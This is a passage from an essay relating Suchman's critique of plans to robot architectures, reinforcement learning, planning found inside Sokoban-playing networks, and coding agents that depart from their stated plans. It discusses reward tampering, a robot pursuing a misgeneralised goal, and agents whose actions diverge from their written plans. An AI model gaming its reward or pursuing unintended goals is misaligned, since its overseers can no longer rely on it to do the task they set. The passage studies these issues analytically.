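His next program, Sonja, made a start on this. *Vision, Instruction, and Action* (Chapman, 1990) describes how it played Amazon, a game in which a warrior explores a dungeon. Sonja could play by itself at the level of a competent beginner, and could also take advice from a person watching the game.

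In one example, the adviser tells Sonja to go in and get the amulet. There are three amulets on the screen, one outside the room and two inside. Sonja rules out the one outside, since nobody would need to go in to get it, and picks one of the others. On the way it has to kill a ghost blocking the door. The adviser then suggests using a knife. Knives can open locked doors or kill monsters, and since there are no locked doors nearby, Sonja throws the knife at a demon. Once inside, it heads for the wrong amulet. The adviser says "No, the other one!" and Sonja turns round and picks up the right one.

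Sonja therefore used instructions without executing them mechanically. It worked out what they referred to, fitted other actions around them and rejected instructions that made no sense. It could handle only a limited range of instructions and analyzed almost no grammar. Because the instructions came from a person, Sonja did not show whether an agent could use its own plans in the same way.

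## What robotics took and what it left

Suchman's critique implies that a robot must respond quickly to its circumstances, interpret a plan before using it, and share with the people around it some understanding of what is going on. Robotics adopted quick response within a few years, but robots began to interpret plans mainly with the arrival of language models. Robot builders have done much less about shared understanding.

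### Brooks's layers

Robots in the early 1980s usually built a model of the world from sensor readings, made a plan from the model and then carried out the plan, as Shakey had. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, the MIT roboticist Brooks (1985) proposed dividing the control system into layers instead. Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour, such as not hitting things. The builder gets one layer working, then adds another on top without changing the first.

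In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) explains how three layers worked on his first robot, Allen, which had a ring of sonar sensors and could measure how far it had travelled.

1. The lowest layer avoided obstacles. It treated every sonar echo as a push away from the object, weakening with the square of the distance, and added the pushes together. A separate reflex stopped Allen when something was right in front of it.
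2. The next layer made Allen wander. Every ten seconds or so it produced a random direction, which it added to the pushes from obstacles.
3. The top layer looked for distant places and headed for them. Its heading replaced the random one, but the pushes still applied.

Suppose the top layer pulls Allen straight ahead with a strength of 1, and an object one metre away pushes it away with a strength of 1. If a person approaches from Allen's left, the push is only 1/4 when she is two metres away, and Allen veers about 14 degrees to the right. When she is one metre away, it veers 45 degrees. Without detecting her, the top layer calculates from the distance travelled that Allen is off course and sends down a correction.

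A later robot, Herbert, wandered round offices collecting empty drink cans. Its modules did not send each other messages. One module parked the robot in front of a can, and the arm's module started moving the arm when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something came between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can. A robot like this can take an unexpected opportunity, such as the pen outside the kitchen in Agre and Chapman's example, because it does not predict what comes next.

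Brooks summed up his approach in the slogan "the world is its own best model". He thought that a robot with good enough sensors would hardly need traditional symbolic representations, a more radical position than Suchman's. He had initially included planning, though. He listed eight levels of competence for a mobile robot, beginning with avoiding contact with objects, and the seventh was making and executing plans to change the world.

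Brooks probably reached these views independently of Suchman. His first paper on the design dates from September 1985, the year of her thesis, and in 1990 he argued from engineering and evolution rather than from studies of people. He pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move around and sense their surroundings, but comparatively little time to get from there to language and expert knowledge. He inferred that moving and sensing were the hard part. Agre and Chapman worked in the same laboratory, and by 1990 Brooks was using "situated activity" to name a weaker form of his approach, so he may have picked up some of the vocabulary from them.

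### Putting the planner back

Herbert was impressive but unreliable. Erann Gat, who built robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reports in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998) that there is no record of it ever retrieving a can without a mistake. Gat also quotes two other researchers who tried Brooks's method and found that similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts. Still wheels, for example, might mean that a can is within reach or that the robot is stuck. They also found that they could not change a lower layer without redesigning everything above it.

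The sensors caused trouble too. Sonar can bounce off a smooth wall at an angle and never return, so the wall seems to vanish. A robot that relies only on its current readings may then drive into it. A planning robot, by contrast, may keep following its plan after the world has changed. Gat calls the result "running researcher syndrome", after the person who has to chase the robot and press its emergency stop.

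A small robot called Tooth, finished in 1989, collected foam cups and took them to a light bulb dozens of times without failing. But its builders could not give it a different task without rewriting its program. At least three groups arrived at much the same solution at about this time. They divided the software into three parts according to what each had to remember:

- A controller runs simple behaviours, such as following a wall, and remembers almost nothing.
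- A sequencer chooses which behaviour to run next, using a memory of what has happened so far.
- A deliberator does slow work, such as planning, that depends on predictions.

Gat's robot Alfred used all three at a 1993 contest, where it was the only robot to complete an event that required finding a coffeepot in a maze and delivering it. Alfred had a map but not its own position on the map. It drove up to the nearest object and followed it for two metres to check that it was a wall. If the wall seemed to vanish, the controller kept Alfred on its last good heading, but stopped it after two metres without a better reading. The sequencer recorded each turn in the wall, and the deliberator compared the turns with the map until only one position fitted. Alfred then searched the places where the coffeepot could be. It could not detect a coffeepot, so somebody had to tell it when it was close. It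 then planned a route to the delivery point.

Gat writes that sequencers like Alfred's were "motivated by human instruction following", and cites Suchman's 1987 book and Agre and Chapman for the observation that people can act on very brief instructions whatever happens along the way. In his own design, the sequencer was in control and queried the planner as needed, so planning was a resource for action in much the sense Suchman meant. In a rival design, the planner gave the sequencer a plan to carry out. In both, however, a programmer had to write the responses to contingencies beforehand. The software could choose between these responses, but it could not interpret an instruction in a situation that nobody had foreseen.

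The Procedural Reasoning System, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky built at SRI International in the 1980s, put Bratman's partial plans into software. It stores goals, beliefs about the world, and a library of procedures written by programmers. Each procedure has a condition for its use, and its steps can themselves be goals. A procedure becomes an intention when the system adopts it, but the system doesn't choose how to achieve a later step until it reaches that step.

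The box robot from the planning example could use such a system. It would adopt a procedure for fetching the box, whose last step is to be in room A with the box. It would look for a way to do that only when it was holding the box. If the door was open, it would choose the procedure for carrying the box through. If somebody had closed the door, it would choose the one that starts by putting the box down. The intention to fetch the box persists throughout, as Bratman's theory requires.

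Agre and Chapman were unimpressed by the "reactive planning" systems of the time, and they counted Georgeff and Lansky's among them. They thought most of these systems resembled the executive half of an ordinary planner, with a library of plans supplied from outside. Their criticism seems fair about where the procedures came from, but a system that waits until it reaches a door before deciding how to get through uses its plan more flexibly than Shakey did.

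### Instructions in ordinary language

Many current robots divide the work in a similar way, with neural networks in place of the hand-written parts. *Beyond Decoupled Control* (2026) describes a humanoid with three levels of control. A language model breaks a task into short instructions, a vision-language-action model turns each instruction and the camera images into commands for the body, and a third program carries out the commands while keeping the robot upright.

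The division may not last. Gat thought that robots needed separate layers only because planners were too slow to control movement directly. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) mentions tests in which GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, selected a robot's actions itself. The model still had difficulty with precise and fast-changing movements.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's technical report on the system of the same name, shows in detail how the levels work together. The system has two main parts, an "orchestrator" that reasons in language and an action model that moves the robot. In one example, a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. The orchestrator looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, decides which clothes are suitable, and tells the action model to pack the rain jacket. The action model breaks this into pieces that take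 a few seconds each, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe. It can break these down further, into phrases such as "move the gripper to the left", before it moves. Meanwhile, the orchestrator uses the cameras to judge when each step is finished.

The developers tested the system on eight long tasks, including packing a suitcase and putting blocks in a drawer. It often scored close to 80%, while the action model alone scored at most 44%. They also tried a more general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the orchestrator, and recorded what went wrong in each case.

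| Type of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as orchestrator | Specialised orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ended a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model did not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Both versions used the same action model, but the one with a better source of instructions had half as many failures. In these robots, plans are more than a way of describing action afterwards.

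The scores of around 80% measure progress, with credit for partial success, so they overstate the robot's reliability. *RoboChallenge* (2025), an outside comparison of several models on real robots, gave π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, an average progress score of 62.2 but a success rate of only 43.7%. On arranging paper cups, it scored 48 for progress but never succeeded. Its success rate fell to 17.7% when a single version of the model had to cover many tasks.

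Newer systems attempt more ambitious tasks. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes a humanoid that fetches a watering can from a table and puts it in a green bin on a bottom shelf, and a reasoning model that can manage tasks lasting several minutes. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced the next version in November and promised better dexterity, reliability and safety.

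### Interpreting, obeying and repeating

The action models do some of the interpreting that Agre and Chapman had in mind. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent model from Physical Intelligence. An instruction such as "open the fridge door" leaves out how to grip the handle, so the model has to work this out from its camera images. It can also interpret indirect descriptions, such as "pick up an object I would use to eat soup", and does so better when a second model generates an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

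*Gemini Robotics 1.5* also describes a recovery. A humanoid was packing a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The action model then generated a text instruction to pick up the bottle with the left hand, though nobody had written a procedure for dropped bottles. This is a single case chosen by the developers, but it is what the view of plans as communication would lead us to expect. The instruction to pack the bottle still applied, and the robot found another way to follow it.

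On a very short timescale, some of these robots still execute plans blindly. The humanoid in *CLIFT* (2026) uses an action model that produces 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and makes no new decision until that movement is finished, although a lower controller keeps the robot balanced. On most of its robots, π0.7 produces one second of movement but uses only the first 0.3 or 0.5 seconds before producing more. A person who moved a cup at the wrong moment could presumably make a robot using either model miss, but the robot would soon try again.

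A more serious difficulty is that an action model may ignore its instructions. Developers train these models largely on recordings of robots doing tasks. Ai and colleagues explain that if the robot in the recordings always does the same thing in a certain scene, the model will often repeat it there whatever anyone asks. An observer might not notice, because people usually ask for that same action. A robot that clears a table when told to may be following the instruction or repeating what the recordings showed, and its success rate would be the same either way.

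They therefore tested π0.7 with instructions that went against its training. In the training recordings, robots put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. In the test, the robot had to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. π0.7 did this much better than earlier models, which is good evidence that the words of an instruction now affect what the robot does.

But a sensible helper might not obey an instruction like that. When a partner shouted "left" and the only turn was on the right, the arcade players whom Agre and Chapman filmed assumed the partner had used the wrong word. Someone asked to throw the plates away would at least check that the person meant it. A robot that stopped to ask would presumably fail the test, because success is defined as obedience. The scoring in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* has a similar bias. Some of its tasks list objects to put in a bag, and a robot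 gets full marks only if it packs them in the exact order. A robot that packed the socks first because they were nearest would lose marks, although most people who want a bag packed would not care about the order.

When an instruction cannot be followed, as when there is no rain jacket in the wardrobe, the action model π0.7 cannot report the problem because it only sends the robot movement commands. In a two-level system, the reasoning model has to detect that the robot is doing nothing useful and either change the plan or ask someone for help. Google DeepMind has started to measure this with a new benchmark, which Parada says includes whether the reasoning model can predict that a task is impossible and whether it asks for human help when it is uncertain.

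So current robots use plans more as communication than as programs. The lower model determines how to carry out each instruction, and often which object the instruction refers to. It is much less able to question whether the instruction makes sense, which people routinely do with each other's instructions.

### Robots and people making sense of each other

Agre and Chapman described people as using their own plans the way they would use other people's, and Physical Intelligence has built a system that works rather like this. A person can talk π0.7 through an unfamiliar job, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one step at a time. The developers then use the coach's instructions to train an upper-level model to give similar ones. The model that moves the robot uses both sets of instructions in the same way, a step that Sonja left open.

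Coaching also restores some of the feedback that the photocopier lacked, because the coach can watch the robot and rephrase an instruction that fails. But Suchman was concerned with understanding in both directions. The people using the copier misread its responses just as badly as it misread their actions, and neither could detect the error. Cameras and speech remove some of the causes. A modern robot that could see the woman holding page two would have far more information than a sensor in the document feeder provides, but it would still have to infer that she thought she was halfway through a job that the copier had finished.

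*Gemini Robotics 1.5* addresses one side of this. Its action model writes a short text before it moves, and the paper points out that people can read the text to predict what the robot will do next. Suchman would want to know whether the text guides the movement or merely accompanies it. The robots made more progress on multi-step tasks when the model wrote these texts, which is some evidence that the texts guide the movement. However, they mostly describe objects and movements. "Pick up the purple water bottle" would alert someone who had meant a different bottle, but not someone who had wanted the bottles left where they were.

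In the published tests, the experimenters decide what an instruction means and score the robot on whether it achieves that, so the tests do not measure whether the robot and a person understand each other. A researcher could recreate the misunderstanding at the photocopier by giving a person and a robot an instruction that each could reasonably understand differently, such as "make four copies", which could mean four copies of page one or of the whole document. It would be useful to measure how long either of them took to notice the misunderstanding.

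## Policies in reinforcement learning

The box robot's rules for open and closed doors formed a policy, but somebody had to write them. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns its policy by trial and error. Its designers choose a reward function, which assigns numerical scores, and the agent gradually comes to favour actions that lead to a higher total.

A policy selects each action from the current situation, so reinforcement learning seems to be the part of AI that came closest to Suchman's view in its treatment of action, though not of goals.

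### The value of being near the box

Researchers write a policy as π(*a* | *s*), the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The rewards that follow add up to the return:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward for the next action, R₂ the reward for the one after that, and so on. The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 when it comes from the next action, 0.9 one action later and 0.81 two actions later.

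The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there. The Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, relates each state's value under the best possible policy, written v\*(*s*), to the values of the states that could come next:

v\*(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ p(*s*′, *r* | *s*, *a*) × [*r* + γ v\*(*s*′)]

Here *s*′ is the next state, *r* is the reward on the way there, and p(*s*′, *r* | *s*, *a*) is the probability of getting both after taking action *a* in state *s*. The sum (Σ) averages over the possible outcomes of each action, and "max" picks the action with the best average.

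Suppose the box robot gets a reward of 1 for carrying the box into room A and 0 for everything else. The task ends when the box arrives, and γ is 0.9. If the door stays as the robot leaves it, we can work out the values by hand, starting from the end.

| State (box still in room B) | Best action | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in B, holding the box, door open | Carry the box to A | 1 | 1 |
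| Robot in B, gripper empty, door open | Pick up the box | 0.9 × 1 | 0.9 |
| Robot in A, gripper empty, door open | Go to B | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Robot in B, gripper empty, door closed | Open the door | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Robot in B, holding the box, door closed | Put down the box | 0.9 × 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Robot in A, gripper empty, door closed | Open the door | 0.9 × 0.81 | 0.729 |

In most of these states the robot can do only one thing. But when it is in room B with an empty gripper and a closed door, it can either open the door or pick up the box. Picking up the box is worth 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.66, because it would leave the robot holding the box behind a closed door. Opening the door is worth 0.81, so under the best policy the robot opens the door first.

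Now somebody closes the door just as the robot is about to carry the box home. The robot goes from a state worth 1 to a state worth 0.729, where its policy is to put down the box. It then opens the door, picks up the box and carries it through. The planning robot made the same four moves, but only after a new search. The robot with a policy makes them without searching or needing to detect that something has gone wrong.

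The Bellman equation can also include the chance that somebody closes the door, which the planner treats as a departure from the plan. If this happens one time in ten while the robot is picking up the box, the value of the state before picking it up falls from 0.9 to about 0.87, and the best action in every state stays the same.

The robot carries on only because its policy covers the closed door. If the door is locked and the robot's sensors cannot tell locked from closed, the robot will keep trying to open it. An agent that is still learning can do better. In Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, the agent keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of how much each action is worth in each state, and corrects it after every step:

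Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + β × [*r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

The part in square brackets is the difference between what the action now seems to be worth and what the agent had expected, where max Q(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the next state. β sets how far the agent moves its estimate. With β at 0.5, every failure to open the locked door lowers the estimate for opening it by 5%. After five failures the estimate has dropped from 0.81 to about 0.63, so the robot tries picking up the box instead. This doesn't help, but the robot has changed its behaviour in a situation nobody had prepared it for.

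Q-learning is model-free, because the agent acts on learned values without predicting what its actions will lead to.

### From Pengi to learned policies

Some early researchers described these methods in language close to Suchman's. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, found reinforcement learning appealing because its systems were "both situated and adaptive". They contrasted it with controllers that search through possible plans and grouped it with Pengi and Brooks's robots. But they thought it differed from those earlier systems because designers had written their reactions by hand, whereas a reinforcement learner acquires its own. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, also related one of his learning systems to universal plans, the tables of actions that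 Ginsberg had attacked.

A documented connection links Suchman, through Agre and Chapman, to people who worked on reinforcement learning. But the idea that an agent should choose each action from its current state predates her critique, since Bellman published the mathematics in 1957. Her critique gave researchers another reason to value policies, and perhaps some of the vocabulary for describing them.

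They also adopted only part of her view of situations. Suchman held that the facts of a situation are not settled in advance. The table of values for the box robot depends on a prior decision that the door and the gripper matter and the carpet doesn't. In most reinforcement learning of the period, the designer decided what counted as a state before the agent took its first step.

Chapman tried to let the agent learn some of this for itself. He had conceded that Pengi did not improve with practice, though he said that he and Agre had designed it with learning in mind. In *Input Generalization in Delayed Reinforcement Learning*, Chapman and Kaelbling (1991) presented the G algorithm, which starts by treating all situations as the same and keeps statistics on how each feature relates to reward. When a feature makes a statistically significant difference, the algorithm begins to distinguish situations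 by it. A box robot using this method should learn to distinguish open doors from closed ones and to ignore the colour of the carpet. In one of Chapman and Kaelbling's tests, the G algorithm reliably found the best policy, while a neural network never did, whatever settings they tried.

Whitehead and Ballard combined Q-learning with representations like Pengi's, which pick out a few objects by their role. They ran into a problem they called perceptual aliasing, in which different situations can look the same to an agent because it attends to only a few things. The agent has to attend to the right objects to learn the task, but it can't tell which objects those are until it has learned the task. To solve this, they built a system that learned where to look as well as what to do. It worked for a restricted class of problems, in which actions always had the same effects and the only reward came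 from reaching the goal.

A decade later, Finney, Gardiol and Oates (2013, work dating from 2002), in *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well*, tested the same combination without adjusting it to the task. Their simulated agent had to pick up a green block after removing anything on top of it. One version saw every block and gave each an arbitrary name. The others had a movable focus of attention and a marker, and used descriptions such as "the block that I'm looking at". The researchers expected these to learn faster because their input was much simpler. The simplest version had 512 possible observations, compared with about 10 billion for the agent that named every block.

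The agents with markers did worse, and an extra block in the scene widened the gap. When such an agent was looking at a red block, it could not tell whether the block was on top of the green one. Remembering its last few actions helped if it had just looked up from the green block, but not if it had been looking around at random, as an agent does before it has learned anything. When picking up blocks depended less on where the agent was looking, the agents with markers learned about as fast as the other agent, or slightly faster, but the policy they learned, though reasonable, was not the best one.

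Pengi did not have this difficulty because Agre and Chapman had decided what it should look at. Choosing an action from the current situation turned out to be fairly easy to automate, but finding out what the situation is, which Suchman thought most needed explaining, was much harder.

### Dyna

A model-free agent learns slowly because a reward affects its estimates for earlier actions only one step at a time. If the box robot starts with all its estimates at zero and β at 0.5, its first successful trip raises only the estimate for carrying the box, to 0.5. On the second trip, the estimate for picking up the box rises to 0.225. The estimate for going to room B stays at zero until the third trip.

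Richard Sutton, then at GTE Laboratories in Massachusetts, dealt with this by giving the agent imaginary experience. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes his family of systems called Dyna. After each real step, a Dyna agent updates its values and records in a model what the action led to. It then takes some imaginary steps, in which it picks a state and an action, uses the model to predict what would happen, and updates its values as if the prediction had come true. Sutton calls the imaginary part planning, and it uses the same calculation as learning from real steps.

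He tested Dyna on a maze with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Halfway through the second trip, the agent with no imaginary steps had learned what to do only on the square next to the goal. An agent that took 100 imaginary steps for each real one had already learned what to do over much of the maze, and by its fourth trip it usually took the shortest route.

Planning in Dyna changes the policy, which selects the action. It never produces a list of steps for an executive to carry out. Sutton describes the policy as "in a sense, a plan", but one that depends entirely on current input. This is Vera and Simon's broad sense of the word. His later summary, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, calls execution "fully reactive", because no planning comes between perception and action. Dyna therefore fits the idea of plans as resources rather well, because planning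 influences what the agent does while the agent still chooses every action from its current input.

A policy can be as inflexible as a plan if the agent has learned it too well. In an experiment similar to closing the door on the box robot, Sutton let three versions of Dyna learn a short route for 1,000 steps, then blocked it and opened a longer one. Two versions used Q-learning and reliably found the new route after about 800 more steps. The third, which stored its policy separately from its values, got almost no further reward, presumably because it had learned such a strong preference for the old route that it hardly tried anything else.

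In another test, he left the familiar route open and added a shortcut. Only one version of the agent found the shortcut, while the others kept to the route that worked. The successful version gave itself a bonus for trying actions it had not tried for a long time, and this bonus grew with the square root of the time since the last attempt. The bonus had a small drawback, because an agent that keeps checking for changes wastes some steps when nothing has changed.

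### Searching before every move

Dyna did its planning in the background. Other systems plan at the moment of decision, and the best known of these is MuZero, which DeepMind built to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without giving it their rules. As Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, explain, MuZero applies a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search to a model of its environment. It learns this model from experience. Before each move, it repeats four steps:

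1. It follows the most promising line of play that it has considered so far.
2. It adds one more move to the end of that line, using the model to predict the result.
3. It estimates how good the resulting position is.
4. It uses the estimate to revise its opinion of every move along the line.

After a set number of repetitions, MuZero plays the move that has come out best. It then sees what actually happens and searches again.

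Like Shakey, MuZero works out sequences of moves, but it acts on only the first, as the people in van Opheusden's board game did.

Searching at the moment of decision is most useful in situations that the policy covers badly. Suppose the box robot has learned in one building that keys open locked doors, and in another that a key hangs on a hook in room B. It may never have faced a locked door with a key nearby, so its policy could be useless there. If its model is accurate, it can combine the two facts by searching. But searching will not help if it has never learned what keys do.

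Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the idea that an agent chooses its action afresh in each situation, and they kept it when they reintroduced planning.

### Where the goal comes from

Suchman also thought that people often come upon something desirable and only then identify it as their goal. Reinforcement learning seems at first to allow for this too. Sutton's agents began with no information about the maze, not even whether it contained a reward. They wandered until they reached the rewarded square, and from then on they headed for it.

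But Sutton had chosen that square before the first trip. His agents are like the woman looking for a flat if she had wanted light from the beginning. If she began to want it only when she saw the flat, her criterion for success changed during the search, and the standard theory does not allow for this. It treats the reward calculation as outside the agent, even when the hardware that performs it is inside the robot. The reward defines the task, and an agent that could change it at will could give itself the maximum reward for doing nothing.

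*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), a long-term research agenda, still has the agent receiving reward from its environment, much as in Sutton's early papers, and calls this the standard perspective. Dyna's bonus for untried actions is a partial exception, because what attracts the agent shifts with its experience. But Sutton wrote the formula for the bonus in advance, to help the agent find more of the original reward.

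Researchers had a good practical reason to keep the reward fixed. If someone looking for a flat changes her standards as she goes, it is hard to tell whether she is getting better at searching or has just changed her mind. With a fixed reward, researchers can compare an agent's performance at the start of training with its performance a million steps later. But this leaves half of Suchman's view unaddressed, because it excludes goals that change during action.

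The reward trains the agent but need not be what the agent pursues. Q-learning uses the reward only to correct the agent's value estimates. After training, the designers could switch off the reward and a robot trained to fetch boxes would keep fetching them, because it acts on its stored estimates.

A trained policy can pursue a goal that its designers did not intend. Suppose a robot is rewarded for fetching a box, and throughout training the box stands under the window in room B. Fetching the box and fetching whatever is under the window would earn exactly the same reward, so the reward function does not determine which behaviour the robot learns. After training, somebody moves the box to a corner and puts a chair under the window. If the robot then opens doors and steers round people to bring back the chair, it is goal-directed in the behavioural sense, because it reliably reaches an outcome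 despite obstacles, but its designers never meant to reward that outcome. The goal came from both the reward and what the robot happened to encounter during training.

This reply recovers part of Suchman's idea, since the robot's goal did take shape through activity. But it took shape over thousands of trials, whereas Suchman was describing what can happen to a person in one afternoon. Once the designers stop training the robot, its goal is as fixed as the reward function was. The reward also limits which goals can emerge, because a robot that ignored everything in room B would have scored nothing and training would have changed it.

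The gap between reward and goal may be narrower in a system like MuZero, because it learns to predict rewards and uses those predictions to choose moves. But if the box had always been under the window during training, those predictions could contain the same mistake.

One cannot infer an agent's goal directly from its reward function, and it is just as risky to infer from its design that it does not plan.

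### Plans in networks that nobody built to plan

The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse. In the version Bush and colleagues used, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish.

Bush and colleagues studied a neural network that learned to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. Its design includes no planner or explicit model of the game, but it has a memory and performs three rounds of internal computation before each move. Earlier work had found that networks of this type beat MuZero at Sokoban and did better with extra time to compute. This looked like planning, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might have produced the same behaviour.

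Under one proposed test, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

They first looked for the plans by training probes on the network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, the probes predicted which direction the player would next enter it from, if at all, and which direction the player would next push a box off it. A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of the 32 numbers the network holds for a square by a learned weight and adds up the results, with a separate set of weights for each possible answer. These probes are too simple to solve the puzzle themselves, but they did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the information about future moves was already in the network.

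When the researchers drew the answers as arrows on the grid, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the arrows became steadily better predictions of what it later did. In some examples, a longer path replaced a direct path to a target that turned out to be blocked.

A path that an observer can read from a network might not affect what the network does. Suchman suspected the same of the plans that observers find behind people's actions. Bush and colleagues tested whether the network's plans affected its behavior by changing them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. Then, without changing the board, they altered the network's internal activity by adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate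 direction at the start of the long one. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size. The table gives the percentage of levels that the network solved by the long route, for changes to each of its three layers.

| What the researchers changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path of the player | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Random pattern instead | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
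| Planned path of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Random pattern instead | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The researchers changed the network's plan while keeping the circumstances the same, which the photocopier study could not do, and the network's behaviour usually changed as well. The plan influenced the network's actions but did not determine them the way a program would. The researchers had to reapply part of the change at every step, and the network sometimes took the short route anyway.

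The evidence is weaker for the second condition, that the network evaluates its plans. It consists mainly of examples in which a better path replaced a bad one, which could happen without anything we would call evaluation.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found similar plans in a network trained on the same game. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, they could predict the network's actions about 50 steps ahead from its internal activity. They also found that it sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level. Training had encouraged this circling, which gave the network more time to compute before it pushed a box, though an observer might have taken it for indecision.

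The group then worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They found that certain parts of the network's memory stand for pushes in particular directions. A high value at a square means that if a box gets there, the player will push it that way. The connections between these parts encode how each push changes a box's position, which amounts to part of a model of the game. The network uses these connections to extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and puts negative values at obstacles. It learned to do this through a method that researchers call model-free. Nobody programmed it to plan, yet it works backwards from its goals, rather as STRIPS did for Shakey.

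A system designed without an explicit plan may still learn to plan during training. "Model-free" describes how researchers trained the network, and "policy" describes its outward behavior. Both terms apply to the Sokoban networks, but we can't tell from either whether a network chooses its action by recalling a habit or by working out a route.

Not every policy contains a plan. Planning helps more in Sokoban than in most activities, because the whole board is visible, nothing moves by itself and mistakes are often permanent. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. A policy can also be too simple to contain a plan, like the box robot's, which is only a table with six rows.

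## Whether language model agents follow their plans

Researchers needed probes to find plans in the Sokoban networks' internal activity, but language model agents often write their plans in English. Anyone with the records can therefore compare what such an agent planned with what it did and what it later reported, which is rarely possible with people.

### A plan in the context

A language model generates text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it, which researchers call the context. To turn a model into an agent, developers add an ordinary program, the scaffold, which runs a loop:

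1. The scaffold gives the model its context: the task, the available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes a message. This may contain reasoning or a plan, and it usually ends with a command, such as opening a file.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the context.
4. The loop repeats until the model writes a final message instead of a command.

If a language model controlled the box robot, it might begin by writing a plan to go to room B, pick up the box and carry it to room A. The plan stays in the context. If somebody closes the door, the scaffold adds this to the context, and the model generates its next command from both. No program counter records that step three comes next, so the model may try step three anyway, open the door first, or do something the plan never mentioned.

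A language model agent's policy takes the agent's own plan as part of its input. The plan is by design a resource for action, because the agent can consult it but nothing in the loop forces the agent to follow it. This design does not determine how much the plan affects the agent, which could ignore the plan completely or follow it so reliably that the plan might as well be a program.

### Coding agents and their own plans

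In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) tested Suchman's view on 5,851 sessions in which software developers used coding agents on their own projects. They could recover both a stated plan and a log of the agent's actions for 2,646 of these sessions. Some plans came from the agents' task lists, and others from sentences such as "I'll read the config", from which a language model extracted the individual steps.

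To compare plans with logs, they sorted every step and action into six types: reading, writing, executing (such as running tests), using the network, organising tasks, and other. They then calculated

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

P is the planned sequence of types, |P| is its length and L is the sequence in the log. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series that occurs in both P and L in the same order, with gaps allowed. Divergence is 0 if every planned step appears in the log in order, and 1 if no planned step appears.

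Suppose an agent plans to read the settings file, fix the login code, run the tests and update the documentation (read, write, execute, write). It actually reads the settings file, runs the tests to see what fails, reads another file and fixes the login code (read, execute, read, write). The longest common subsequence is read, execute, write, so the divergence is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. A developer would probably judge the divergence to be larger, because the agent never updated the documentation or ran the tests after its fix. The formula matches the fix to the planned documentation update because both count as writing.

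The average divergence was 0.36. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured abandonment, the share of planned action types that never appear in the log, which averaged 27.7%.

Diverging from the plan seemed to do no harm. Divergence did not predict whether a developer later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). An odds ratio of 1 means no association, but the interval is also consistent with a moderate effect in either direction. Later changes are also an imperfect measure of harm, because developers rewrite good code and overlook bad code. The result is decent evidence that departing from a plan is not usually a sign of trouble, but it doesn't show that the departures were improvements.

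The 27.7% is a rough figure. The broad action types hide some departures, as in the example. On the other hand, the researchers checked 171 extracted steps by hand and found that the agents had not stated 33 of them, so skipping one of those was not a departure from a stated plan. The plans in the task lists also matched poorly with those in the sentences. In some sessions, the developer may have asked for something else halfway through.

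Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that, on average, 87% of the action types that agents executed appeared in no stated plan. They warn against taking this as evidence of a great deal of improvisation, because a typical session had six planned steps and 59 actions. Even an agent that followed its plan perfectly would do many things the plan did not list.

### What the agents reported afterwards

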